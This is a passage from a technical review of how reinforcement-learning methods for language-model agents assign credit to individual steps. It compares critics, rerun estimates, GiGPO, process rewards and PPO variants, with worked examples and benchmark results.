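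*SPO++* (2026) adapts the method to agents whose attempts finish at different times, by fixing the baseline when each attempt starts. Its formula requires a "repeatable task identity", so the method doesn't work for a negotiation that takes place only once.

### Rerunning from intermediate points

Developers can estimate the value at any point in an attempt by returning to that point K times, letting the policy carry on, and averaging the returns:

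$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

Kazemnejad and colleagues use this Monte Carlo estimate for maths problems, with K = 9 by default. They feed the partial solution back into the policy and sample continuations, which they use to estimate values but not as training examples. The advantage of each step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it.

With enough continuations, this method gives the useful test its correct +0.10 even though the attempt failed. How many it takes depends on the size of the effect. If each continuation scores 0 or 1, the variance of the estimate is V(1 − V)/K. With K = 10, the standard error of the difference between the values 0.50 and 0.60 is

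$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{10} + \frac{0.6\times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.22$$

which is more than twice the difference itself. Overwriting the file is easier to detect, because it lowers the value by 0.40 and the standard error is 0.20. A standard error of 0.05 for the test would take about 196 continuations per point. In an attempt with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, doing this at every turn would mean about 12,500 continuations. If these were on average half as long as the full attempt, they would come to roughly 800 million tokens.

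Training doesn't need this much precision. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the update is correct on average for any K, so the random errors average out over many updates. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for their 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. In their experiments, the better credit more than made up for the extra time. A critic avoids the extra sampling, but its errors can be systematic.

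### What a rerun has to restore

When a model solves a maths problem without tools, the text so far is the whole state, so feeding it back in lets the model continue from that point. Most reinforcement learning environments can't be restarted from an intermediate state. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that Gym, a standard interface for such environments, only supports a reset to the initial state.

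To estimate the value of an intermediate state by rerunning an agent from it, developers need to restore the environment as well as the transcript. Suppose the agent has overwritten a file, and developers give the policy the transcript up to that point but connect it to a fresh copy of the repository. The agent will then try to repair an intact file, and developers will learn little about the value of the original state. If the agent works in an isolated container, they can solve this problem by saving the container's disk and running processes at each turn. They can't do the same for a live website whose prices have changed, a database that other programs have since written to, or a user who remembers the first conversation.

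Zhang therefore distinguishes feeding the text back in, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring a checkpoint of the environment. Zhang also gives an example in which the text doesn't show even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. A hidden condition determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every attempt succeeds. Always taking the first action could score 0.5 higher on average than always taking the second, or 0.5 lower, and the observations fit both possibilities equally well. No method that relies only on transcripts and scores, including a critic, can determine which is true.

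### Attempts that pass through the same state

Feng and colleagues get some credit for single steps without any reruns. Their method, GiGPO, starts several attempts at a task from the same state and then looks for states that occur more than once. It compares the returns of all actions taken from such a state S:

$$A^{\text{step}} = R_t - \text{mean}(\text{returns of all actions taken in } S)$$

Developers can also divide this by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. The method then adds the result to the advantage of the whole attempt.

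Suppose three of the four attempts in the example begin by writing the same test and later score 0, 1 and 1, while the fourth edits the code at once and fails. The average return is 0.5 from the starting state and 0.67 from the state after the test. Without discounting or division by the standard deviation, the failed attempt gets these advantages:

| Action | Whole attempt | Step | Total | Correct advantage |
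|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| Overwrite the file | −0.50 | −0.67 | −1.17 | −0.40 |
| Attempt the repair | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Submit | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The last two actions get no step advantage because no other attempt reached the same states, so the useful test gets twice the penalty of the unsuccessful repair. Training on the whole group still favours writing the test, because it gets +1.00 in each of the two successful attempts. But when the only reward is a final 0 or 1, a failed attempt has a return of 0, and its step advantage, 0 minus an average of zeros and ones, is never positive. GiGPO gives each repeated state its own baseline, like a critic at λ = 1, and therefore can't reward a good action in an attempt that failed later.

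It nevertheless did much better than methods that score only whole attempts. Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
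|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The critic did worst with the small model but slightly better than GRPO with the larger one. That gap is within the spread between runs, and all methods used the same training settings, so these results are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned critic would do. GiGPO's lead over GRPO is better supported. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) reran both methods with the small model, and GiGPO scored 85.5% against GRPO's 75.8% on ALFWorld and 67.6% against 56.8% on WebShop. GiGPO's additional calculations took only 0.54 seconds of a training round of about 363 seconds, or roughly 0.15% (the paper's own figure of less than 0.002%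 doesn't match its timings).

GiGPO requires an environment that allows several attempts from the same starting state, attempts that return to the same states, and software that recognises when they do. Household rooms and shop pages suit the method well, and on ALFWorld more than 65% of the step groups had at least two members. But two coding agents would rarely write exactly the same test. Without repeated states, GiGPO becomes equivalent to GRPO, and developers who want credit for single steps would need another way to assign it, such as asking a language model in hindsight.

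Comparing actions taken from matching states can still mislead, because an agent may see the same page before and after it has ruled out a product, and the best next action differs between the two. Fan and Liu therefore compare only actions with the same recent history, but this left 33.7% of steps on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld without any signal. To provide some of the missing signal, they average the returns of attempts that reached a state and use these averages as a critic's predictions are used at λ = 0. In the example, writing the test would get 0.67 − 0.50 = +0.17 from this part of the calculation, even in the failed attempt. Their full method reached 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop. This suggests that value estimates for intermediate states can help agents even when they are simple averages, at least where states recur.

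### Process rewards

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses one. It normalises the step scores across the group, and the advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{\text{steps } j \text{ ending at or after } t} \tilde{r}_j$$

A critic also gives a number for each step, but the algorithm uses it to compute TD errors rather than as a reward. In the failed attempt, these errors sum to 0 − 0.50 whatever the predictions in between, so an agent can't raise the total by adding steps. Process rewards change the objective because each one adds to the agent's total reward. If every new test earned 0.1, an agent that wrote ten pointless tests and then failed would collect as much as one that fixed the bug at once and got a final reward of 1.

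The same model can serve either purpose. If developers used the correct values from the example as rewards for reaching each state, the failed attempt would receive 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90, and an agent that idled for ten turns in the state with value 0.60 would receive 6.

In DeepSeek's tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with process rewards outperformed GRPO with outcome rewards alone. The two versions also had different objectives, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better credit assignment.

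Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss depends only on the probabilities of the two complete answers, so it assigns no credit to individual steps.

### Requirements compared

| Method | Extra rollouts | Extra model | Credit per step | Works with one attempt | Fails when all attempts in a group score alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic (PPO) | None | Yes, usually as large as the policy | Yes | Yes | No |
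| GRPO | Several attempts per task | No | No | No | Yes |
| RLOO | Several attempts per task | No | No | No | Yes |
| Running mean over all tasks | None | No | No | Yes | No |
| Running mean per task | Eight per task at the start in Xu and Ding's version | No | No | Only if the task has come up before | No |
| Monte Carlo estimates | K continuations per point | No | Yes | Yes, if developers can restore the state | Only if all continuations score alike too |
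| GiGPO | Several attempts per task | No | Only at repeated states | No | Yes if all fail; if all succeed, only discounting leaves a difference |
| Process reward model (changes the objective) | None for the scores themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it normalises over a group | No |

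## Direct tests of how accurate critics are

A critic can assign credit to single steps without reruns or groups, but only if its predictions are roughly right. Researchers can check this directly on text-only tasks. They take partial solutions, have the policy finish each one many times, and compare the average score with the critic's prediction. Nearly all such tests use maths problems, because restarting an agent partway through a task would also mean restoring its environment.

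### Three measures of accuracy

Even a perfect critic would show some error when compared with the average over many continuations, because that average is only an estimate of the true value. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.125 with 16 continuations and 0.03 with 256.

The simplest measure is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and these reference values. *Explained variance* compares that error with the spread of the values:

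$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (V_i - \hat{V}_i)^2}{\sum_i (V_i - \bar{V})^2}$$

Here V is the reference value of a state, V̂ is the critic's prediction, and V̄ is the average reference value. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and a critic that does worse than that scores below 0. To measure *ranking accuracy*, researchers sample several possible next steps from the same state and count how often the critic gives its highest score to the step with the highest reference value. With n candidates, random guessing is right 1/n of the time.

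These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a test contains an easy problem and a hard one, with two candidate steps for each:

| Next step | True value | Flat critic | Reversed critic | Shifted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, step A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Easy problem, step B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Hard problem, step A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Hard problem, step B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
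| Mean squared error | | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Explained variance | | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Correct rankings | | none (ties) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The reversed critic has an explained variance of 0.94 because it correctly identifies the harder problem, and the difference between problems accounts for most of the spread. But it scores the worse step higher in both pairs, so at λ = 0 it would train the policy in the wrong direction. The shifted critic does badly on the first two measures, but it ranks both pairs correctly, and an error that is the same everywhere does no harm on average.

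Ranking accuracy also has limitations. It doesn't reflect the size of the differences between steps, so confusing two nearly equal steps counts as much as missing a disastrous one. If the candidates are about equally good, which of them counts as the best depends on noise in the reference values.

During training, developers often compute explained variance from the returns they already have rather than from repeated continuations. Even a perfect critic then usually scores well below 1, because it can't predict luck. For example, suppose returns are either 0 or 1, and half the states have a value of 0.2 and half have 0.8. The values have a variance of 0.09 and the returns have a variance of 0.25, so the best possible score is 0.36.

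### The VinePPO test

*VinePPO* did much to discredit PPO's critic for reasoning tasks. The paper first appeared in 2024 and is the source of the rerunning method described above. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two open models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (high-school competitions). They tuned PPO's settings extensively, then used the same settings for VinePPO. Every method got 64 attempts per question.

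Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic by comparing its predictions with reference values, estimated from 256 continuations at each reasoning step. For the larger model on MATH, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference value started low and gradually rose to 65%. VinePPO's own estimates, each from nine continuations, were that accurate 70–90% of the time throughout training. The critic often mistook hopeless states for promising ones and vice versa, and its errors grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the openings of solutions, which resemble the training data, and generalised poorly to the more varied later steps.

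The 0.05 criterion is rather crude. If the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, both off by more than 0.05. VinePPO's high score therefore suggests that most states had values near 0 or 1, where the continuations nearly all agree.

The ranking test is stronger evidence against the critic. Given five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance (20%) for most of training, and only slightly more often later. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that they had trained it well. The two results are compatible if the critic, like the reversed one in the table, mainly predicted which problems the policy could solve.

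Most steps hardly change the chance of success, which makes ranking difficult. In one example, where the model has to find the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that complete the square raise its chance of success by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six have no effect. But VinePPO's estimates identified the best of the five candidates with high accuracy, so there were real differences that the critic could have detected.

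In training, VinePPO achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models and on both sets of problems. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times as fast with the small model, using 9 times fewer updates, and 1.51 times as fast with the larger one, using 2.8 times fewer, even though each round took longer. Its accuracy also rose as the number of continuations per point increased from 1 to 3 to 9. When the policy sampled its answers with more randomness, VinePPO learned faster, while PPO's training broke down at the highest level of randomness.

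The comparison changes both the value estimates and how the algorithm uses them, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that the two methods differ only in the estimates. They tuned PPO and settled on λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, whereas VinePPO also uses the estimated value after each step. VinePPO's gains therefore come partly from more accurate values and partly from a formula that removes the effect of chance in the remaining steps. PPO could have used a similar formula at a lower λ, but with such a poor critic it would probably have done worse.

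The study covers only small, older models whose answers were at most 1,024 tokens long. Later tests use newer models and longer answers, and show more precisely what critics get wrong.

### Knowing the problem but not the step

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared a critic with a simple baseline that gives every state in an attempt the average score for that problem. They trained a critic with 1.5 billion parameters on attempts by a fixed policy and tested it on about 5,000 states from 1,000 maths problems. On problems new to the critic, its average absolute error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the problem's average over 40 attempts. On problems it had trained on, its error was 0.152, and its predictions clustered tightly around the group average.

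This is a demanding comparison, because 40 attempts at a problem give a far better estimate of its difficulty than the usual 8 or 16. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so part of both errors is noise. But the critic clearly missed information in the partial solutions. Chen and colleagues also averaged the scores of attempts that had produced the same numbers so far, and this simple rule reduced the error to 0.136. It didn't help on science questions, where there are fewer numbers to match.

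Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, looked at how values change within single attempts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and measured the true values at 19 points in each of 64 answers, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true values often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions hardly moved or sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*.

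They attribute it partly to the critic's training loss. At λ = 1, every state in an attempt has the same target, the final reward R. If the critic's predictions v over an attempt have the average v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of }(v-R)^2 \;=\; (\bar{v}-R)^2 \;+\; \text{variance of }v$$

The second part penalises any variation within the attempt. In the failed coding attempt with values of 0.50, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, the correct predictions give a loss of 0.165. The flat critic, which predicts their average of 0.35 all four times, has a lower loss on this one attempt, 0.1225.

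That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct values give the lowest average loss over many attempts. The penalty does harm when data are limited and the critic can reduce its loss by recognising an attempt and predicting the same outcome throughout. Li and colleagues also point to a second cause. Neighbouring states share almost all their text, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update thousands of times and pulls the critic's predictions for those states together.

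To correct this, they train the critic on only three or four widely spaced states per answer. In their comparison, this reduced the squared error by 36% at 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60%, and by 21% at 90%. The critic's architecture stayed the same, so at least part of the original error came from how they had trained it.

Longer training helps as well. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary critic with 4 billion parameters on about 560,000 scored attempts at maths problems. Its explained variance rose from −32, when the new value head produced arbitrary numbers, to about 0.55. They then measured how often the critic scored a successful attempt above a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Between the first and last saved versions, this figure rose from 0.913 to 0.965 across all problems, and from 0.765 to 0.842 when both attempts were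 at the same problem. Choosing the shorter attempt instead of using the critic gave 0.583.

The gap between the two figures was widest early in an attempt. After 256 tokens, the critic scored 0.958 across problems but was close to chance at telling apart attempts at the same problem. After 4,096 tokens, its score on attempts at the same problem reached 0.84, and it was at least as high for attempts that had not yet produced an answer, so the critic did learn to judge unfinished work. But predicting which of two long attempts will succeed is easier than choosing the better of two next steps, because the attempts may differ by many steps.

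*Unlocking the Critic* also reports that, among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, the critic tended to give longer ones lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. The critic had apparently learned that long answers tend to fail, and it gave them lower scores even when they were correct.

### Critics that reason in text

An ordinary critic reads a partial solution and produces a number in a single pass. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too little computation for the task. They first tested whether larger critics do better by training critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size and ran each setup with ten random seeds. The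 test covered 14,190 states from 1,024 maths problems, with 16 continuations per state.

Critics of all five sizes had similar errors, and the results varied sharply between seeds. Developers therefore can't rely on a larger critic to make better predictions, at least with this method and amount of data.

Their alternative, GenAC, uses a *generative critic*, a language model that writes a short analysis of the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate. The critic first imitates analyses written by GPT-5, and then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

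$$1 - (R - \hat{v})^2$$

where R is the final result of the attempt and v̂ is the critic's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average reward is highest when v̂ equals the policy's chance of success, so the target is the same as in ordinary critic training.

The generative critic had a lower error at every size, improved as it got larger and varied less between seeds. It was also better at ranking possible next steps, which Shan and colleagues tested on 1,024 problems with 32 continuations per candidate:

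| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

With two candidates, the ordinary critic was right about 1.2 times as often as guessing, and with eight, about 1.6 times as often. Shan and colleagues say it quickly approaches chance as the number of candidates grows, but the accuracy expected from guessing also falls. The critic was poor, though better than the one in the VinePPO test. The generative critic still missed the best of eight candidates two times in three. Some of those misses must be due to near-ties and noise in the reference values, but it is hard to say how many without an estimate of how well a perfect critic would score.

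They also tested critics that they had trained only on maths problems from one collection on three other sets of questions. The figures are mean squared errors:

| Test questions | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 0.0666 | 0.0531 |
| MATH500 (easier maths) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 |

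The generative critic's lead grew on unfamiliar questions. This is encouraging, because a critic would need this kind of generalisation to guide learning on new tasks. However, only the figures within a row are comparable. Both critics had lower errors on the hard AIME problems than on the training collection, probably because the policy fails most of them and a value near zero is easy to predict. The science result lacks a comparison with a constant prediction, so it doesn't show how much skill either critic had on those questions. All four tests also used the same policy.

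Better predictions led to modestly better training. After 200 steps, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.90% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.39% for VC-PPO (a version of PPO that trains an ordinary critic in advance), 50.22% for GRPO and 49.93% for RLOO. Shan and colleagues ran GenAC only once. Three runs of VC-PPO averaged 50.85%, and the best reached 51.23%, 0.67 percentage points below GenAC. Most of GenAC's gain over GRPO came from two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On AIME 2025, GenAC did slightly worse than GRPO.

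GenAC also used about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO. By the paper's estimates, it used 4.5 times as much in total as GRPO, including the critic's preparation. A fair comparison would give GRPO the same amount of computation for more attempts or training steps, but Shan and colleagues didn't run one. They expect that judging longer segments, or training the critic on only some of its analyses, would reduce the computation GenAC needs.

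The training runs used λ = 1, so they made little use of the critic's ability to rank steps. In one of the paper's examples, the critic gives a correct start a value of 0.6, then lowers it to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. At λ = 1, the correct steps would still get negative advantages if the attempt failed. GenAC's gain is therefore evidence that a more accurate baseline helps, but it doesn't show whether the critic is good enough to replace the final result.

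### Why a strong general model can be a poor critic

GPT-5 is far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter policy in these experiments, but it predicted that policy's chances of success poorly. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to act as the critic, its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5's error rose to 0.164 when the prompt left out the policy's size and success rate.

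The reason is that value is the chance that *this* policy will succeed, not the quality of the work so far. Suppose a partial proof takes a correct but difficult route. A strong model might complete it nine times in ten and a weak one once in ten, so its value is 0.9 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second. A judge that only checks whether the steps are correct would give the proof the same score in both cases.

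*VinePPO* gives a small example of this. The model had to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction, and one of its steps correctly rewrote the 2 as 14/7. That step lowered the model's estimated chance of success by 0.3, and the next step, also correct, raised it by 0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues comment that neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. Part of these changes may be noise, because the estimates used so few continuations, but a correct step can lead a particular model to a form it handles badly.

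In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a broader test. They used 50 continuations per step to find the steps that substantially changed a model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice decided to look for an error, in almost the same words. The first of these steps had no effect, while the second led to the discovery of a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. When language models were prompted to pick out the important steps, larger models did better, but they still fell well short of the best score that the noise in the data allows. A model that Du and colleagues trained for this task came close to that limit on wrong answers but remained far from it on correct ones.

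They conclude that the text only partly reveals which steps matter. Without tools, the text is the whole state, so it determines the value for a fixed policy. But to work out that value, a critic also needs to know how the policy will continue. It has to learn this from the policy's own results and keep learning as the policy changes. So developers can't just use the strongest model as a ready-made critic, although giving it more examples of the policy's successes and failures might help. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at this.

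### Does complexity theory explain the errors?

Shan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why ordinary critics fail, based on two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose size is limited in the same way and whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Many computations in P seem to require a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, and circuits with a fixed number of layers can't carry out such a chain.

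The argument has four parts:

1. Guhao Feng and Han Zhong proved that there are families of decision tasks in which computing the value of a state under the best policy is as hard as any problem in P.
2. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, if its depth is fixed and its numerical precision is limited.
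3. Most researchers believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.
4. If they are right, no ordinary critic can compute the correct values for all of these tasks, however wide it is. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can, provided that it may write enough of them.

To predict whether an agent will complete a partly filled Sudoku grid, a critic must work out whether the entries so far fit the solution, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave an ordinary critic the solved grid as an extra input, which the policy never saw. Of their four training experiments, this one showed the largest improvement over a critic without extra input. The solution follows from the puzzle, so it saved the critic computation but in principle gave it no new information. This suggests that lack of computation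 was an obstacle here.

Concluding that the theorem explains the errors on maths problems is a much bigger step, because the theorem concerns exact values in the hardest cases of specially constructed tasks, as the inputs grow without limit. A critic needs only approximate values on typical problems of limited length. A function can be easy to approximate in most cases even if it cannot be computed exactly in every case.

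Another gap is that the first part concerns the best possible policy, while a critic predicts the success of the current one. It may be possible to close this gap. A policy that reasons at length can carry out any computation in P, so predicting its result in a single pass could be just as hard, though this would again be a statement about the worst case.

Some of the measurements also suggest causes other than the architecture. Results varied sharply between seeds. If the architecture were the only limit, well-trained critics of the same size would have about the same error, so the worse runs must have failed for some other reason. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* used sparse training to reduce an ordinary critic's error without adding computation per prediction. Larger critics were no more accurate, which fits the theory but could also result from a shortage of data, or from a training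 loss that flattens the predictions of large and small critics alike.

The generative critic's success is ambiguous too. Its analyses averaged about 300 tokens, whereas the policy's answers grew to around 4,000, so it can't have worked through most of the remaining solutions step by step. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires more reasoning than is practical. Their two critics also differ in more than the written analysis. The generative one predicts once per segment of about 120 tokens rather than at every token, and it is trained by reinforcement learning rather than regression. Two other differences had little effect. The full method's error was 0.051, compared with 0.056 without the imitation of GPT-5 and 0.058 without the information about the policy.

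The theory therefore gives good reason to expect that a one-pass critic can't compute some values, but not that this limit caused the errors in these tests. To separate the explanations, researchers could train both kinds of critic on the same widely spaced states, with much more data. If the one-pass critic became equally accurate, developers could keep it and change only how they train it. If it didn't, each accurate prediction might require several hundred tokens of reasoning. That would add a lot of text if the critic made a prediction every 120 tokens, but proportionally less for agents, where it could make one per turn. In the set-up with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, a 300-token analysis after each turn would add only about 15% to the text the models must generate.

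## Training experiments that repair the critic on long reasoning

A critic that ranks next steps badly could still be useful in training, and most of its errors could come from a simple fault in its setup. To test both possibilities, researchers have changed the critic, or how PPO uses it, and measured how well the policy then solves problems. Most of these experiments use competition maths, where the policy writes one long answer and a program checks the result. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

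### Two faults behind PPO's collapse

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ordinary PPO on problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The verifier does not reward short answers more than long ones, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that tokens near the start of an answer had higher advantages than later tokens.

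The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which is trained to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score. Suppose the critic predicts 0.1 at the start of an answer and 0.5 near the end. Most TD errors are then positive, even if the policy's real chance of success never changes. GAE adds these errors up, so the early tokens get too much credit.

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues freeze the policy, let it answer many problems, and train the critic on the actual final scores before PPO begins. This is called *value pretraining*. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining led to overfitting.

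The other fault is that the final reward fades with distance from the end of the answer. At λ = 0.95, its weight in the critic's training target drops from about 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end to about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> at 1,000, so for most of a long answer the critic learns from its own predictions. If each round of training carried the outcome back by about 20 tokens, the outcome would take about 400 rounds to reach the start of an 8,000-token answer, although a critic that generalises between similar states would learn faster. The repair is the split already described, with λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy.

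The two repairs, together called VC-PPO, raised the score on AIME from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. In a longer experiment that allowed answers of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. VC-PPO led only in maths, which made up most of the training data. GRPO did slightly better on science questions (49.4% against 48.8%), and the two were almost level on programming problems.

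Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's λ | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

This is good evidence for bootstrapping. At λ = 0.99 the estimate spans about 100 tokens, so most tokens in a long answer got practically all their credit from the critic, yet the policy learned more than it did from the final score with a baseline. But DeepSeek's PPO did much better at λ = 1, without bootstrapping, than at the usual setting, and *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on the critic's training loss, also found λ = 1 best for the policy.

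### VAPO's seven changes

*VAPO*, a later ByteDance paper, keeps both repairs and adds the length-adaptive λ described earlier. It also makes four changes that have little to do with the critic. Removing the changes one at a time gave these scores on AIME 2024:

| Change | Effect | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | PPO starts with a critic that fits the policy | 11 |
| Separate λ | The critic learns from actual final scores | 33 |
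| Length-adaptive λ | Advantage estimates span more tokens in longer answers | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Unlikely tokens can gain probability faster | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Long answers count for more | 53 |
| Imitation loss | The policy also learns to copy its own correct answers | 54 |
| Group sampling | The policy answers 512 problems 16 times each instead of 8,192 problems once | 55 |
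| None removed | | 60 |

Plain PPO scored 5%. The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the full method's lead over plain PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, and a drop doesn't measure how much one change contributes by itself. Still, the three largest drops came from removing changes to the critic or to how PPO uses it.

The paper compares this result with the 50% reported for DAPO, a critic-free method based on GRPO. VAPO matched that score with 40% fewer update steps, but each of its steps also includes training a critic. VAPO takes its higher clipping limit and token-level loss from DAPO, so they don't explain the 10-point gap. The imitation loss might explain much of it, because removing that loss shrinks the gap to 4 points. All three runs of the full method peaked at 60–61%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

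### Updating the policy before the answer is finished

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* comes closest to testing Sutskever's idea of learning before the final result is known. Answers can be up to 24,000 tokens long, but the policy writes at most 8,000 tokens per round. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy continues its unfinished answers and starts new ones in place of those it has completed.
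2. The verifier scores the answers that are now complete.
3. The policy trains on the tokens it wrote in this round, including those in unfinished answers.
4. The critic trains only on completed answers, using their actual scores.

For an unfinished answer, the method assumes that the next token would leave the value unchanged. The last token's TD error is then zero, and earlier tokens get credit only from changes in the critic's predictions. Developers can leave out of the policy update the most recent tokens, whose estimates are the least reliable. The policy can thus train on the first 16,000 tokens of a 24,000-token answer before the verifier scores it.

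The method did not reduce accuracy. It reached 61.88% on AIME 2024 with the same base model as VAPO, and it matched PPO on long answers in 60% less time. Most of the time saved came from keeping processors busy while the longest answers finished.

However, the experiment used λ = 0.95 for the policy, so waiting for the verifier would hardly have changed the credit for most tokens. The result shows that a policy can learn well from short-range changes in a critic's predictions, as long as the verifier keeps correcting the critic. It doesn't show that learning before an answer finishes is as good as learning from the outcome, which would require a comparison with a run at λ close to 1 that waits for every answer to finish.

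The success is also surprising, given how badly critics ranked next steps in the direct tests. ByteDance's 32-billion-parameter critic may have been better than the smaller ones in those tests. Or a weak signal may be enough when training averages it over a very large number of tokens.

### Two small critics instead of a large one

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried to reduce the computing resources that critics need. They found that a 0.6-billion-parameter critic could improve an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less than a full-size critic could. Averaging two small critics barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model, saw the same data and made nearly the same predictions.

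AsyPPO trains two critics, each on a different half of the answers to every problem, so their errors differ more and averaging their estimates removes more of the error. It also ignores the advantages at the 20% of states where the critics agree most, on the theory that there is little left to learn there. Where the critics disagree most, it switches off the term that encourages the policy to vary its choices.

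Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, though a single critic of that size couldn't. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, AsyPPO scored about 3 points higher than GRPO on average over four maths benchmarks. It used about 20% less peak memory than PPO and saved around 20 seconds per training step, out of roughly 800.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better value estimates. In one test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, ignoring the states where the critics agreed added about 6 points, which is roughly AsyPPO's whole lead over PPO at that size. AsyPPO also still needs a group of answers to each problem, because it divides them between the critics.

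### Switching the critic off when it adds noise

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, keep an ordinary critic but use it only when its explained variance is positive. Measured against actual returns, explained variance is

$$\text{EV} = \frac{S - E}{S + N}$$

where S is the variance of the true values, E is the variance of the critic's errors, and N is the variance due to luck after the state in question. In the earlier example with values of 0.2 and 0.8, S is 0.09 and N is 0.16. If E is 0.04, explained variance is 0.2 and the critic reduces noise. If E is 0.12, explained variance is −0.12, and a constant baseline would be better.

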